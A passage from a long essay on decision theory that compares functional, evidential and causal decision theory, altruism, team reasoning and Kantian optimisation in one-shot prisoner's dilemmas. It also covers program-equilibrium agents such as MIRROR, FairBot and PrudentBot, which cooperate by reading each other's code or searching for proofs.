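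1. No real agent can carry out the ideal theory's calculations. She approximates them, for instance by sampling some of the possible outcomes or using rules of thumb.
2. Two agents will approximate the theory differently, so they run different algorithms, and each algorithm needs its own node in the diagram.
3. Arrows run from the ideal theory to both approximations, but no arrow runs from one approximation to the other.
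4. When an agent sets the output of her own approximation, the other player's output stays the same.
5. Defecting then pays her more whatever the other player does, so she defects.

An evidential version of FDT avoids the last two steps. The agent treats her output as evidence about what the ideal theory recommends, and therefore about what the other player's approximation will return. If the two approximations are similar enough, she cooperates.

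For example, suppose an agent thinks the ideal theory is as likely to recommend cooperating as defecting, and each player independently follows its recommendation 90 per cent of the time. The players then make the same choice 82 per cent of the time. Under the evidential version, she expects $820,000 from cooperating and $181,000 from defecting. Under the causal version, the other player's chance of cooperating stays at one half, so she expects $500,000 from cooperating and $501,000 from defecting. The two versions disagree in the same way as EDT and CDT, with the ideal theory as the common cause of the players' choices.

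The evidential version has the same weakness here as in the case of the friendly siblings. If the agent works out that the ideal theory recommends cooperating, her own choice gives her no further evidence about the other player's, and she expects $900,000 from cooperating and $901,000 from defecting. Kollin allows for this by requiring that nothing the agent knows "screens off" the correlation. He also admits that two poor approximators might overlook their correlation entirely.

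Kollin accepts that FDT agents cooperate with perfect psychological copies. A passage in *Cheating Death in Damascus* extends the argument to a twin who runs "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm, but Kollin objects that the passage doesn't explain why an approximation is enough.

Kollin considers several ways to rescue the causal version. One is that both players might follow the ideal theory exactly on easy problems, including this one, and approximate it only on hard ones. He replies that they would then have to draw the line between easy and hard problems in exactly the same place, because he treats each node as a complete table of what an algorithm recommends in every situation, so tables that differ in even one entry are different nodes.

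That requirement seems too strict. In FDT's formula, the agent sets her function's output on her present inputs, so its output on other problems is irrelevant. Two players who handle this game identically could share a node for it, as Soares's point about the small shared part suggests. Kollin considers dividing situations this finely, but doubts that there is an obvious way to do it or that agents can see their situation in enough detail. His objection is then about inputs, since real players rarely have exactly the same probabilities and diagram.

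There may also be a natural way to approximate the theory that both players would find. Kollin thinks this would help the evidential version at least as much as the causal one, because it would raise the correlation, while the causal version would still need the two methods to agree exactly. A player with more computing power would also have to give up some accuracy to match a weaker one.

A more ingenious proposal has each player choose as if she were setting the output of the ideal theory, on which both players' approximations depend. If both do this, both cooperate. But a player who knows the other is reasoning this way expects her to cooperate and can gain by defecting. The other player can work this out too, so Kollin expects both to defect.

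The causal version does better if one program is built from the other. If the second player's approximation takes the first player's output and adds noise, an arrow runs from the first to the second, and the first player has a reason to cooperate. The second player has no such reason unless an arrow also runs back to the first.

One commenter on Kollin's post replies that Kollin takes the rules for drawing nodes too seriously. For the commenter, the diagrams are practical models of what happens when an agent decides, and different agents may reasonably draw them differently. This view would let an agent give two similar programs a common node if that predicted their behaviour well. But a shared gene could also support good predictions, so the agent would still need a reason to treat the correlation between the programs as depending on her output and the correlation due to the gene as only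 a result of common origin.

Other writers sympathetic to the timeless family concede that the problem is open. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* says that without a test of whether two agents are similar enough on a particular decision, FDT is only a "Self-FDT" that reliably cooperates with copies with identical source code. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) defends FDT's recommendations as promises that an agent would have been wise to make in advance, but acknowledges in a footnote that the agent still needs an account of what a similar player would do if she chose differently.

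### How likely an exact match has to be

An agent who cannot tell whether the other player shares her algorithm can assign a probability to it. A commenter on *I want to review FDT; are my criticisms legitimate?* suggests treating imperfect likeness as uncertainty about whether two functions are equivalent. Kollin also considers this idea, but argues that there are so many ways to approximate a theory that the probability of sharing one "would not suffice". The probability required depends on the payoffs.

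Let q now be the agent's credence that the other player is an exact copy. If he is not, assume that his choice is independent of hers and that he cooperates with probability c. An FDT agent should cooperate if

q(R − P) > (1 − q)[c(T − R) + (1 − c)(P − S)].

The left-hand side is her gain from cooperating if he is a copy, and the right-hand side is her loss if he is not, each weighted by its probability. With the standard sums, she gains $999,000 in the first case and loses $1,000 in the second, so she should cooperate if q is above 0.001. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (1 + c)/(3 + c).

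| If he is not a copy, he | Credence needed, standard sums | Credence needed, 5/3/1/0 |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | 0.001 | 1/3 |
| Cooperates half the time | 0.001 | 3/7 |
| Cooperates | 0.001 | 1/2 |

The middle row agrees with the matching threshold for EDT. With an even chance of matching anyone who is not an exact copy, a credence of 0.001 in an exact copy makes the total chance of a match 0.5005, and a credence of 3/7 makes it 5/7. EDT and the causal version of FDT can recommend different actions when players who are not exact copies are also correlated. Suppose the approximators who match 82 per cent of the time have one chance in ten thousand of being exact copies. An evidential agent still cooperates, but under the causal version of FDT defecting is worth $900 more.

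Using credences also helps with MacAskill's objection that under FDT a tiny physical change can alter what an agent should do. Demski replies that any theory that picks the best option has such switching points. But the two options are usually almost equally good at those points. If changing one line of the other player's code removed the arrow between the players, the advantage of cooperating would drop at once from $999,000 to minus $1,000. If the agent instead has credence q that the arrow exists, the advantage is $1,000,000 × q − $1,000, which falls smoothly as q falls.

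Two runs of the same deterministic program on the same input easily pass every threshold in the table, provided the players know they are such runs. Whether other players pass depends on how much has to match. The chance that two people, or two versions of an AI model, compute the same function across all possible problems is practically zero, but they are much more likely to settle a game with four payoffs by the same short procedure. The chance of that could well exceed one in a thousand. Kollin's point that there may be infinitely many procedures does not rule this out, because most players could be using one of a few simple ones.

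A credence of a third or a half is much harder to justify, and a good record of matching may not be enough. Suppose players in a population match 90 per cent of the time, and each cooperates 90 per cent of the time. Independent players would already match 82 per cent of the time, so if exact copies explain the rest, only about 44 per cent of pairs are copies. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for cooperating in this population is about 49 per cent. An FDT agent who knew only these figures would expect about 2.83 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so she should defect.

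## Which opponents get cooperation, and whether likeness is itself a reason

An agent that uses timeless decision theory or a related theory cooperates if the other player's choice varies with the output of the agent's own algorithm, and varies enough for the agent to gain by cooperating. It therefore defects against some players who closely resemble it and cooperates with some who don't.

### The problems on which the theories disagree

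In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an agent of the timeless family cooperates while a causal agent defects if three conditions hold.

1. The other player's choice depends on the output of the agent's algorithm.
2. The agent's act does not cause the other player's choice.
3. The dependence is strong enough for the payoffs.

If the first condition fails, both agents hold the other player's choice fixed and defect. If the second fails, both may cooperate. For example, if the other player watches your move and then copies it, your cooperation causes hers, and a CDT agent takes that into account. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) states the general rule that FDT can differ from CDT only if something besides the agent's own act depends on her decision function.

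For the third condition, let x be the probability that the other player cooperates if your algorithm returns "cooperate", and y the probability that she cooperates if it returns "defect". You should cooperate if

x(R − S) − y(T − P) > P − S.

With the standard sums, this reduces to x − y > 0.001, so your output only has to shift the other player's chance of cooperating by more than a tenth of a percentage point. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it becomes 3x − 4y > 1. If the other player never cooperates with defectors, this holds only when she cooperates with cooperators more than a third of the time. If she always cooperates with cooperators, it holds only when she cooperates with defectors less than half the time. A causal agent sets x equal to y, so neither inequality ever holds for that agent.

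Topper uses payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1 and a player who matches your choice 80 per cent of the time. You expect 5.8 from cooperating and 5.2 from defecting, so under FDT you still cooperate. You would stop if the matching probability fell below 75 per cent.

### Five opponents

A causal agent defects against all five opponents below. An agent of the timeless family cooperates with the first and usually with the second.

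| Opponent | Her choice | If she cooperates | If she defects | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Her output settles both choices |
| Player of the same theory with other goals | Cooperate, if both use the same procedure for this game | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Her output settles both choices |
| CDT agent | Defect | $0 | $1,000 | The opponent defects either way |
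| Rock marked "cooperate" | Defect | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | The rock "cooperates" either way |
| Fixed defector | Defect | $0 | $1,000 | The opponent defects either way |

Suppose one FDT agent wants only to collect stamps and another wants only to build lighthouses. If each ranks the four outcomes as in the standard table, their calculations differ only in the words "stamps" and "lighthouses", which can be swapped like the colours of the red and blue rooms. Each then has the same reason to cooperate as she would have with an exact copy.

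Identical goals can even remove the dilemma. When one player defects and the other cooperates, T is the value of that outcome to the defector and S is its value to the cooperator. If both players just want more lighthouses, no matter who builds them, they value that outcome equally, so T equals S and the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. Exact copies can face a prisoner's dilemma only if their goals refer to themselves, as when each wants money for herself.

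Different goals can prevent cooperation when the players have different amounts at stake. Suppose the stamp collector has the standard payoffs, the lighthouse builder has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each starts by estimating a 60 per cent chance of a match. That is too low for the lighthouse builder, who defects. The stamp collector would have cooperated at 60 per cent, but she can work out that the lighthouse builder will defect, so she defects too.

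Following the same theory is also not enough for cooperation when FDT agents approximate it differently. *Logical counterfactuals are brittle use conditionals* argues that their outputs may then be only correlated.

The players' overall resemblance matters less than how they make this particular choice. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to cooperation between distant agents, describes your influence over a near-copy as a property of particular decisions rather than of agents. An FDT agent could therefore cooperate with a stranger who follows FDT and defect against her twin sister who follows CDT, even if the sisters agree about nearly everything else.

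An opponent's willingness to cooperate is also not enough to make an FDT agent cooperate. Topper designed a simulated population with equal numbers of FDT agents, players who always defect and players who always cooperate. The last group was included largely to show that FDT agents do not reward unconditional cooperators. Before each game, a player receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose FDT agents cooperate only when the signal indicates another FDT agent. With Topper's payoffs, an FDT agent who sees that signal expects about 6.2 from cooperating, and would expect 4.3 if FDT agents defected on seeing it. If the signal indicates an unconditional cooperator, the agent expects about 9.7 from defecting and 6.7 from cooperating.

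### When it pays to cooperate with a rock

The verdict on the rock assumes that the agent expects to meet only the rock. Soares describes a population in which the verdict changes. One opponent in ten is a rock marked "cooperate", and the other nine are conditional cooperators, who can predict the agent and cooperate only if she would cooperate both with them and with a rock.

| The agent's policy | Expected payoff, standard sums | Expected payoff, 5/3/1/0 |
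|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | $1,000,000 | 3 |
| Cooperate with rocks only | $100,900 | 1.2 |
| Cooperate with conditional cooperators only | $100,100 | 0.5 |
| Defect against everyone | $101,000 | 1.4 |

An updateless agent cooperates with everyone, including the rocks. Defecting against a rock would earn her an extra $1,000, but the conditional cooperators would have predicted this and defected against her. An agent who considered only the current game would defect against the rock.

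With the standard sums, she keeps cooperating with rocks unless they make up more than 99.9 per cent of the population, but with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she stops when they make up more than half.

The stakes matter as well as the numbers, because she cooperates with a rock only to get cooperation from other players. If the payoffs in games against rocks were k times the standard ones, cooperating with everyone instead of no one would cost her an average of $100 × k in those games and gain her $899,100 in the others. She would therefore defect against everyone if k were above 8,991.

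### The by-product view

Soares uses examples like the rock to correct a common misunderstanding, that agents of the timeless family are friendly towards one another. In his view, they cooperate because cooperating gets them more of what they want, whatever that is. He makes the same point with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which someone fills both boxes without predicting anything. An agent who takes one box in the original problem takes both here, because their contents no longer depend on her choice.

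The by-product view can be tested by separating likeness from gain.

| | She gains by cooperating | She does not gain |
|---|---|---|
| The other player is like her | Exact copy: cooperate | Copy whose switch has jammed: defect |
| The other player is unlike her | Accurate predictor who matches her: cooperate | Rock: defect |

Ines and Tom faced the copy with the jammed switch. It still reasons as the agent does, but the agent gains nothing by cooperating with it.

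Another way to remove the gain is to give only one of two copies a switch. The copy with the switch can keep $1,000 or give it up so that the other gets $1 million. An FDT agent keeps the money if she always knew that she would have the switch. But if a coin toss decides who gets it, each copy expects, before the toss, $500,000 if the one with the switch gives and $500 if she keeps the money. An updateless agent therefore gives, even after learning that she has the switch and will get nothing in return. Her choice depends on the chance that she could have been the one to receive the million, though it looks like generosity towards a copy.

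The opposite test replaces the copy with a player who reasons quite differently but predicts people well and does whatever she predicts you will do. If she is right 90 per cent of the time, you can expect $900,000 from cooperating and $101,000 from defecting, the same as with a copy who matches you 90 per cent of the time. Topper calls such cases predictive dilemmas and distinguishes them from twin dilemmas. One of his examples is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in a desert and would value being left there at minus $1,000,000. A driver will rescue him only if she believes his promise to pay $1,000 in town, and her judgement of whether he is lying is right 70 per cent of the time. The hitchhiker expects to lose $300,700 if he is someone who would pay and $700,000 if he is not. An FDT agent pays, although the driver need not reason like him. Programs that read each other's code can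 also depend on each other without being alike.

*Three reasons to cooperate*, a forum post, separates likeness and prediction from kindness. Two strangers from distant civilisations meet once. A player who cooperates has a 1 per cent chance of dying, and a player who defects gives the other a 2 per cent chance of dying. Defecting is safer for each, but both are safer if they both cooperate. The post gives each reason a number:

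- K is how much you value the other player's survival compared with your own.
- C is how much your cooperating raises the probability that she cooperates because you are similar.
- R is how much it raises that probability because she predicts you. (This R is not the payoff for mutual cooperation.)

You should cooperate if K + C + R is above 0.5. With the standard sums, the threshold would be about 0.001, since you give up $1,000 and each reason is measured as a fraction of $1,000,000. Valuing each of the other player's dollars at a fifth of a cent has almost the same effect as your choice shifting hers by a fifth of a percentage point, so a player's cooperation reveals little about her reasons. But only K would give a causal agent a reason to cooperate if she is sure that she is not inside the other player's simulation.

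According to the post, C is probably not large between strangers, because much of the correlation may disappear once you know how other people have played, and prediction alone would probably give players little motive to cooperate unless they are extremely good at it. A commenter replies that people predict their friends quite well in situations like this.

These verdicts follow from the FDT formula, which has no term for likeness. They show what an FDT agent does, and someone who thinks likeness is a reason in itself can reject the formula or add to it. Altruism, team reasoning and Kantian optimisation are three ways of explaining cooperation without it.

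### Altruism towards copies

An altruist towards copies adds her copy's payoff, multiplied by some weight, to her own. If she otherwise follows CDT, a weight above 0.001 makes her cooperate with an exact copy under the standard payoffs. She also cooperates if the copy's switch is jammed in either position. She defects against the CDT agent, the fixed defector, the rock, and any player with other goals whom she doesn't count as a copy.

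Altruism does not always remove the dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, a player who weights both players' payoffs equally values mutual cooperation at 4, mutual defection at 3 and either unequal outcome at 2.5, so she should defect if she expects the other player to defect. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, say that the same is true with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. But mutual cooperation is then worth 3, either unequal outcome 2.5 and mutual defection only 1, so cooperating dominates.

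Complete altruists face what Parfit called the altruists' dilemma. Suppose each of two players can either give the other $1,000 or take a million for herself, and each cares only about the other's money. Giving dominates, so they both give and each gets $1,000. Each would prefer that they both take, because the other would then get a million. If the players are copies of each other, the decision theories disagree about this game just as they do about the prisoner's dilemma.

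Altruism and likeness can also work together. *Three reasons to cooperate* imagines the game between civilisations taking place all over a very large universe. If you cooperate, players who resemble you are slightly more likely to cooperate too. They bear the cost, and whoever they happen to meet gets the benefit. An evidential agent should then cooperate if

2 × (average C) × (average K) > average of (C × K).

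If both averages are 0.1 and C and K are unrelated, the left-hand side is 0.02 and the right-hand side is 0.01, so she should cooperate. This holds however small the averages are. But if half of the players have C = K = 0.2 and the other half have zero for each, both sides are 0.02 and she has no reason to prefer either act. Caring most about those who resemble you can therefore weaken the case for cooperating, because they are the ones who bear the loss.

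The main objection to altruism as an account of the twin case is that the payoffs already include any concern a player has for her copy, and the account gives a player who doesn't care about her copy no reason to start. Likeness may lead some people to care, as kinship does, but that explains what they want rather than how they should choose.

### Team reasoning

Team reasoning changes who is choosing, rather than what the players want. In *Team reasoning and cooperation*, Gold (2014) contrasts the usual question, "What should I do?", with "What should we do?" A team reasoner looks for the combination of acts that best promotes the team's goal, then does her part in it.

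Supporters of team reasoning often begin with a game called Hi-Lo, where two players each choose H or L. Each gets 2 if both choose H, 1 if both choose L, and nothing if they differ. Nearly everyone chooses H. Yet under standard game theory, a player should choose H only if she expects the other to, and the other should choose H only if he expects her to. Caring about each other's payoffs does not help, because the players always get the same amount. Players who reason as a team can choose H because both choosing H is best for the team.

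The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the two main versions of team reasoning. In Bacharach's, a player sees the game as a problem "for us" with some probability ω. If she does, she chooses what is best for the team, allowing for the chance that the other player does not see it that way. Bacharach does not say exactly what the team's goal must be. If it is the total payoff, then with the standard sums a team reasoner cooperates even when the other player is certain to defect. She gets nothing, but she raises the total from $2,000 to $1,001,000.

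A team that dislikes unfairness may rank the unequal outcomes below mutual defection. Score mutual cooperation 1, mutual defection 0 and an unequal outcome −0.5. If the players take up the team's point of view independently, the plan that each cooperates if she does so has an expected score of

ω² − ω(1 − ω),

which is positive only if ω is above one half. For exact copies, the unequal outcomes drop out and the expected score is ω, so the plan is worthwhile however small ω is. Likeness matters here because a team reasoner's copy is a team reasoner too.

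Sugden objects that nobody should end up worse off by reasoning as a member of a team. In his version, a player acts on team reasoning only if she has reason to believe that the others identify with the team and will do the same. She therefore defects against a CDT agent or a fixed defector. If she endorses team reasoning herself, she has reason to believe that an exact copy will too, but the theory gives two copies who do not endorse it no reason to cooperate.

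Neither version treats the rock as a member of a team, so a team reasoner facing it reasons as an individual and defects. A player with different goals can be a member, but the team's goal is then harder to define. Adding up the payoffs requires a way to compare stamps with lighthouses. Without one, the players can agree that mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection, but not on how to rank the outcomes in which only one of them cooperates.

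*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) objects that team reasoning is too permissive, because some team goal will justify any outcome that can't be improved for one player without making another worse off. For example, if Alice gets 5 and Bob gets 0 when she exploits him, and each gets 3 when both cooperate, a team that gives nine-tenths of the weight to Alice's payoff and one-tenth to Bob's would value the exploitation at 4.5 and mutual cooperation at 3.

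A deeper objection to team reasoning is that it doesn't explain why a player should think as a member of the team. Bacharach treats this as a matter of psychology, and Sugden treats it as a choice that rationality does not require. The philosopher Susan Hurley hoped that a theory of rational choice could determine whether the individual or the group should act. Gold and Colman doubt it, because reasoning about the best means to a goal already assumes an agent who has that goal. They think that showing people ought to identify with a group will require an appeal to morality. Team reasoning therefore explains why cooperating is rational for a player who already thinks in terms of "we". An FDT agent, by contrast, asks what is best for herself even when she cooperates with a copy.

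### Kantian optimisation

The economist John Roemer also leaves the player's own interests unchanged, but in *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism* (2017) he has her ask, "What's the strategy I'd like both of us to play?" He calls this Kantian optimisation, after Kant's principle that you should act only on rules you could will everyone to follow. The player considers only outcomes in which everyone does the same thing, and picks the one best for her.

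In a symmetric game, a simple Kantian equilibrium is a strategy E that maximises V(E, E), a player's payoff when both play E. If the players do not randomise, they cooperate, since R is greater than P. Roemer also allows them to choose a probability of cooperating. For payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, his formula gives a probability of two-thirds, as superrationality does.

Roemer distinguishes this from altruism, because a Kantian need not care what the other player gets. He shows that the players would act the same way if each were maximising both players' combined payoff, but doubts that people have this aim in mind. His examples include recycling when nobody is watching, which he thinks many people do because they would like everyone to do it.

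A Kantian who asks only this question cooperates with all five opponents, including the rock and the fixed defector. Roemer also describes conditional Kantians, who cooperate only if enough other people do. A conditional Kantian would defect against the CDT agent and the fixed defector, but she could still cooperate with the rock, since she can be sure it will "cooperate".

The usual objection is that self-interested players can exploit Kantians. Sloev and Lianos (2026) show this in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* for a game in which two players contribute to something they both use. They call a player a Nasher if she maximises her own payoff while taking the other's contribution as fixed. A Kantian instead asks whether she would gain if both contributions were multiplied by the same number.

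Suppose each player's payoff is the sum of the two contributions minus half the square of her own contribution. Two Nashers contribute 1 each and get 1.5. Two Kantians can contribute 2 each and get 2. If a Kantian meets a Nasher, the Kantian contributes about 1.62 and gets 1.31, which is less than she would get if both were Nashers. The Nasher contributes 1 and gets 2.12, more than each player gets when both are Kantians.

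Sloev and Lianos remove this advantage by having the Kantian multiply only the part of each contribution above 1, the amount a Nasher would give anyway. The Nasher gives nothing above 1, so the multiplication leaves his contribution unchanged. The Kantian therefore expects no more from him and contributes 1 herself, so both get 1.5. Two Kantians can still contribute 2 each, but Sloev and Lianos have to assume that they do, because contributing 1 each also passes the test. They leave open how players would come to choose this starting point.

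In a prisoner's dilemma, the number to multiply could be each player's probability of cooperating. For an opponent who is certain to defect, that probability is zero and stays zero when multiplied, so the Kantian defects too. She is therefore protected against a defector if she uses the original form of the multiplication test, but not if she uses Roemer's simpler question.

Other defences also restrict whom a Kantian cooperates with, or what she can lose. *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* finds that Kantians do better than Nashers if they can tell whom they are playing, but that natural selection favours Nashers otherwise. Grillo (2026) proposes a theory in which agents universalise their choices and everyone is guaranteed to do better than in the Nash equilibrium.

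Even if nobody can exploit a Kantian, it remains unclear why a player who wants the highest payoff should ask Roemer's question. Roemer considers the Nash equilibrium the rational solution in a game that really is played once, and does not claim that asking his question there is rational. He thinks Kantian reasoning requires trust, which people build through experience. In *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier* (2020), he concedes that he had been ambiguous about whether Kantian optimisation is a rational approach or a moral one.

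An exact copy would supply the missing reason, but only for a player who already accepts that impossible outcomes should not affect her choice.

These are the accounts' verdicts on the five opponents. The altruist cares only about exact copies, Bacharach's team maximises the total payoff, and both team reasoners identify with any opponent who could be a member.

| Opponent | Timeless family | Altruist towards copies | Bacharach | Sugden | Kantian |
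|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Same theory, other goals | Cooperate, if the procedure is the same | Defect | Cooperate, if payoffs are comparable | Cooperate, if assured | Cooperate |
| CDT agent | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Rock | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Fixed defector | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |

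All five cooperate with an exact copy, so they don't differ in that case. None of them treats likeness as a reason for everyone to cooperate. The altruist responds to it because of what she happens to want, Sugden's team reasoner uses it as assurance, and the Kantian ignores it. Tom's principle that one should cooperate with those who reason as one does would need a separate defence.

### Whether cooperation is "merely a side effect"

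On the by-product view, agents of the timeless family cooperate because doing so maximises expected utility. People sometimes call this cooperation "merely a side effect" of the maximising, which can wrongly suggest that it is less rational than the maximising, or not really rational. Any theory that tells agents to maximise expected utility derives every rational act in this way. A causal agent defects because defecting has the highest expected utility by her method of calculation, and nobody concludes that her defecting is only an accident of her theory. If FDT is the right theory, cooperating with a copy is as rational as any other act that maximises expected utility.

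"Side effect" is also a misleading term for something an agent does on purpose. In Roemer's example of a real side effect, he teaches his daughter the quadratic formula and gets a warm glow when she understands it, but the glow is not why he teaches her. An FDT agent's cooperation is more like the teaching, because she deliberately chooses it as the means to her million. The side effect, if there is one, is the million that her copy receives.

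FDT derives cooperation from a more basic rule, as the other accounts do, so this does not count against it. Bacharach's team reasoner derives cooperation from the team's payoff, the Kantian from her own payoff when everyone acts alike, and the altruist from a weighted sum of payoffs. The accounts disagree about what to maximise and what to hold fixed.

Cooperation with a copy could still be special in several ways. For example, an agent might value it for its own sake, but that value would then be part of her payoffs, and agents with other preferences need not share it.

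She might also adopt it as a working rule, since someone who often meets copies and has little time to calculate could do well by always cooperating with them. The rule would be justified by the gains it usually brings, so she should drop it when she learns that a copy's switch has jammed.

Tom's principle is a stronger claim, because it requires cooperation even when cooperating leaves one worse off. It is coherent, since people accept other limits on the pursuit of their own ends, such as keeping a promise that has become inconvenient. But the argument that an FDT agent should cooperate with an exact copy does not support it, because that argument relies entirely on her getting a million instead of a thousand by cooperating. Gauthier tries to show on different grounds that rationality itself can require such limits.

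FDT's advice to cooperate with an exact copy is unusual in how little it depends on what the agent wants. An agent who must choose between the two acts without randomising needs to know only that R is greater than P, which is true for every player in every prisoner's dilemma. The advice therefore applies to both a miser and a saint, provided the game is still a prisoner's dilemma for them. The advice to defect against a rock is equally general, though, since it requires only that T is greater than R and that no one else's choice depends on how the agent treats the rock.

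## Cooperation between programs that can read each other

Two computer programs can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if each can read the other's code before it chooses. Game theorists study this in program games, where each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input and then cooperates or defects on her behalf. The payoffs are the usual ones, but a player's choice of program can affect what the other player's program does.

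### Matching code

In the 1980s Binmore suggested studying players who wear their Gödel numbers on their foreheads. A Gödel number encodes a whole program as a single number. Binmore did not think this would make cooperation rational, but Howard (1988) used the idea in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* to make the symmetry argument precise. He imagined a tournament between programs instead of asking what rational people would do. Shortly before publication, he discovered that Preston McAfee had found the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper.

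If two programs each try to predict the other's move by running it, neither ever finishes, because each run starts another. Howard's program MIRROR avoids this problem by comparing the opponent's text with its own instead of predicting what the opponent will do. It cooperates if the texts are identical and defects otherwise.

Howard lets a program recognise its own text by writing a set of instructions and then repeating them in quotation marks. The program follows these instructions to check whether the opponent's text consists of the quoted passage, once without quotation marks and once with them.

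In his example, five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect all play one another, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each defector gets 1 point from each of its nine games. Each MIRROR gets 2 points from each of the other four MIRRORs and 1 from each defector, for a total of 13.

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave this kind of result its modern form. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could gain by submitting a different one. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. With the standard sums, two MIRRORs form a program equilibrium.

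1. If both players submit MIRROR, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets $1,000,000.
2. If you submit anything else, the texts differ, so the other player's program defects.
3. You then get $1,000 if your program defects and nothing if it cooperates.
4. You therefore lose at least $999,000 by changing your program.

Dominance reasoning fails here, as in the bicycle lock case, because your choice of program affects what the other program does.

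The second step applies to any change, however small. If you add one space to your copy of MIRROR, both programs find a mismatch and defect, which costs each player $999,000. Howard noticed that a population could split into many types, each cooperating with its own members and defecting against nearly identical types.

He suggests comparing only the subroutine each program uses to play the prisoner's dilemma. This also answers the objection that two identical programs are really one individual, because the programs could then differ in every other way. The shared subroutine plays the same role as the short calculation that Soares thinks two strangers might share.

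Howard also points out that one could write two programs that recognise each other but not themselves, so that each cooperates with the other and defects against its own copy. Code matching therefore uses similarity only as a convenient way to identify which programs to cooperate with, and another way would work as well.

Program equilibria need not be fair or cooperative. Tennenholtz proves that players can reach any combination of expected payoffs that the game allows, provided each gets at least what she could secure if the others tried to minimize her payoff. In the standard game that minimum is $1,000, so two programs that always defect are an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, your program always cooperates and mine cooperates once in a thousand games, but each defects if the other's text is not the expected one. On average, you would get $1,000 and I would get $1,000,999.

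### Programs that look for proofs

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, wanted programs that could work out whether to cooperate with an unfamiliar opponent. Their simplest example, FairBot, searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe what programs do.

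If arithmetic proves only truths, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it. The outcome between two FairBots is less obvious. Each one's move depends on the other's, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look consistent.

In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Löb's theorem states that arithmetic can prove a statement S whenever it can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true".

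If arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove such a statement for every S, though one might expect it to. When S is "0 = 1", the statement amounts to the claim that arithmetic never proves 0 = 1, and so that it is consistent. Kurt Gödel had shown that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". The argument then goes as follows.

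1. From the two programs' code, arithmetic can prove that if B has a proof, A is true, and that if A has a proof, B is true.
2. It can therefore prove that if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would supply a proof of each.
4. Arithmetic can therefore prove that if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove "A and B".
6. Each FairBot's search therefore succeeds, and both cooperate.

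The argument does not rely on the two programs having the same text. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do many that use different systems of axioms. The outcome does depend on which action requires a proof. If two programs cooperated by default and defected only if they found a proof that the other would defect, the same six steps would show that both defect.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which costs its owner $1,000 under the standard sums. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if the opponent passes two tests:

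- There is a proof that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- There is a proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass, and in each case the circular argument from Löb's theorem then gives mutual cooperation.

The second test needs a slightly stronger set of axioms. Proving that FairBot defects against a defector requires showing that FairBot will find no proof that the defector cooperates. This requires arithmetic to be consistent, so PrudentBot takes the consistency of arithmetic as an extra axiom for this test. The test is essential because, as Barasz and colleagues show, any program of this kind that considers only how its opponent treats it and provably cooperates with FairBot must also cooperate with an unconditional cooperator.

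| Program | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| PrudentBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

PrudentBot defects against an unconditional cooperator, just as an agent of the timeless family defects against the rock. For readers who find this ungrateful, Barasz and colleagues give the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could in principle mutate and make its host ill enough to go to hospital, where it might cause a larger outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates by not mutating, but nobody would infect their friends out of gratitude.

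PrudentBot is not the best program against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with an unconditional defector, so it defects against PrudentBot. If any two proof-searching programs of this kind ever act differently, there is a third that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Barasz and colleagues think a program is unlikely to meet a TrollBot by chance, but they have no formal definition of a natural opponent. The best policy depends on which opponents one expects to meet, as it does in Soares's population of rocks and conditional cooperators.

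### Limits on computation

FairBot and PrudentBot, as defined above, may have to search through infinitely many proofs, but a real program has to stop. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studies a FairBot that searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none.

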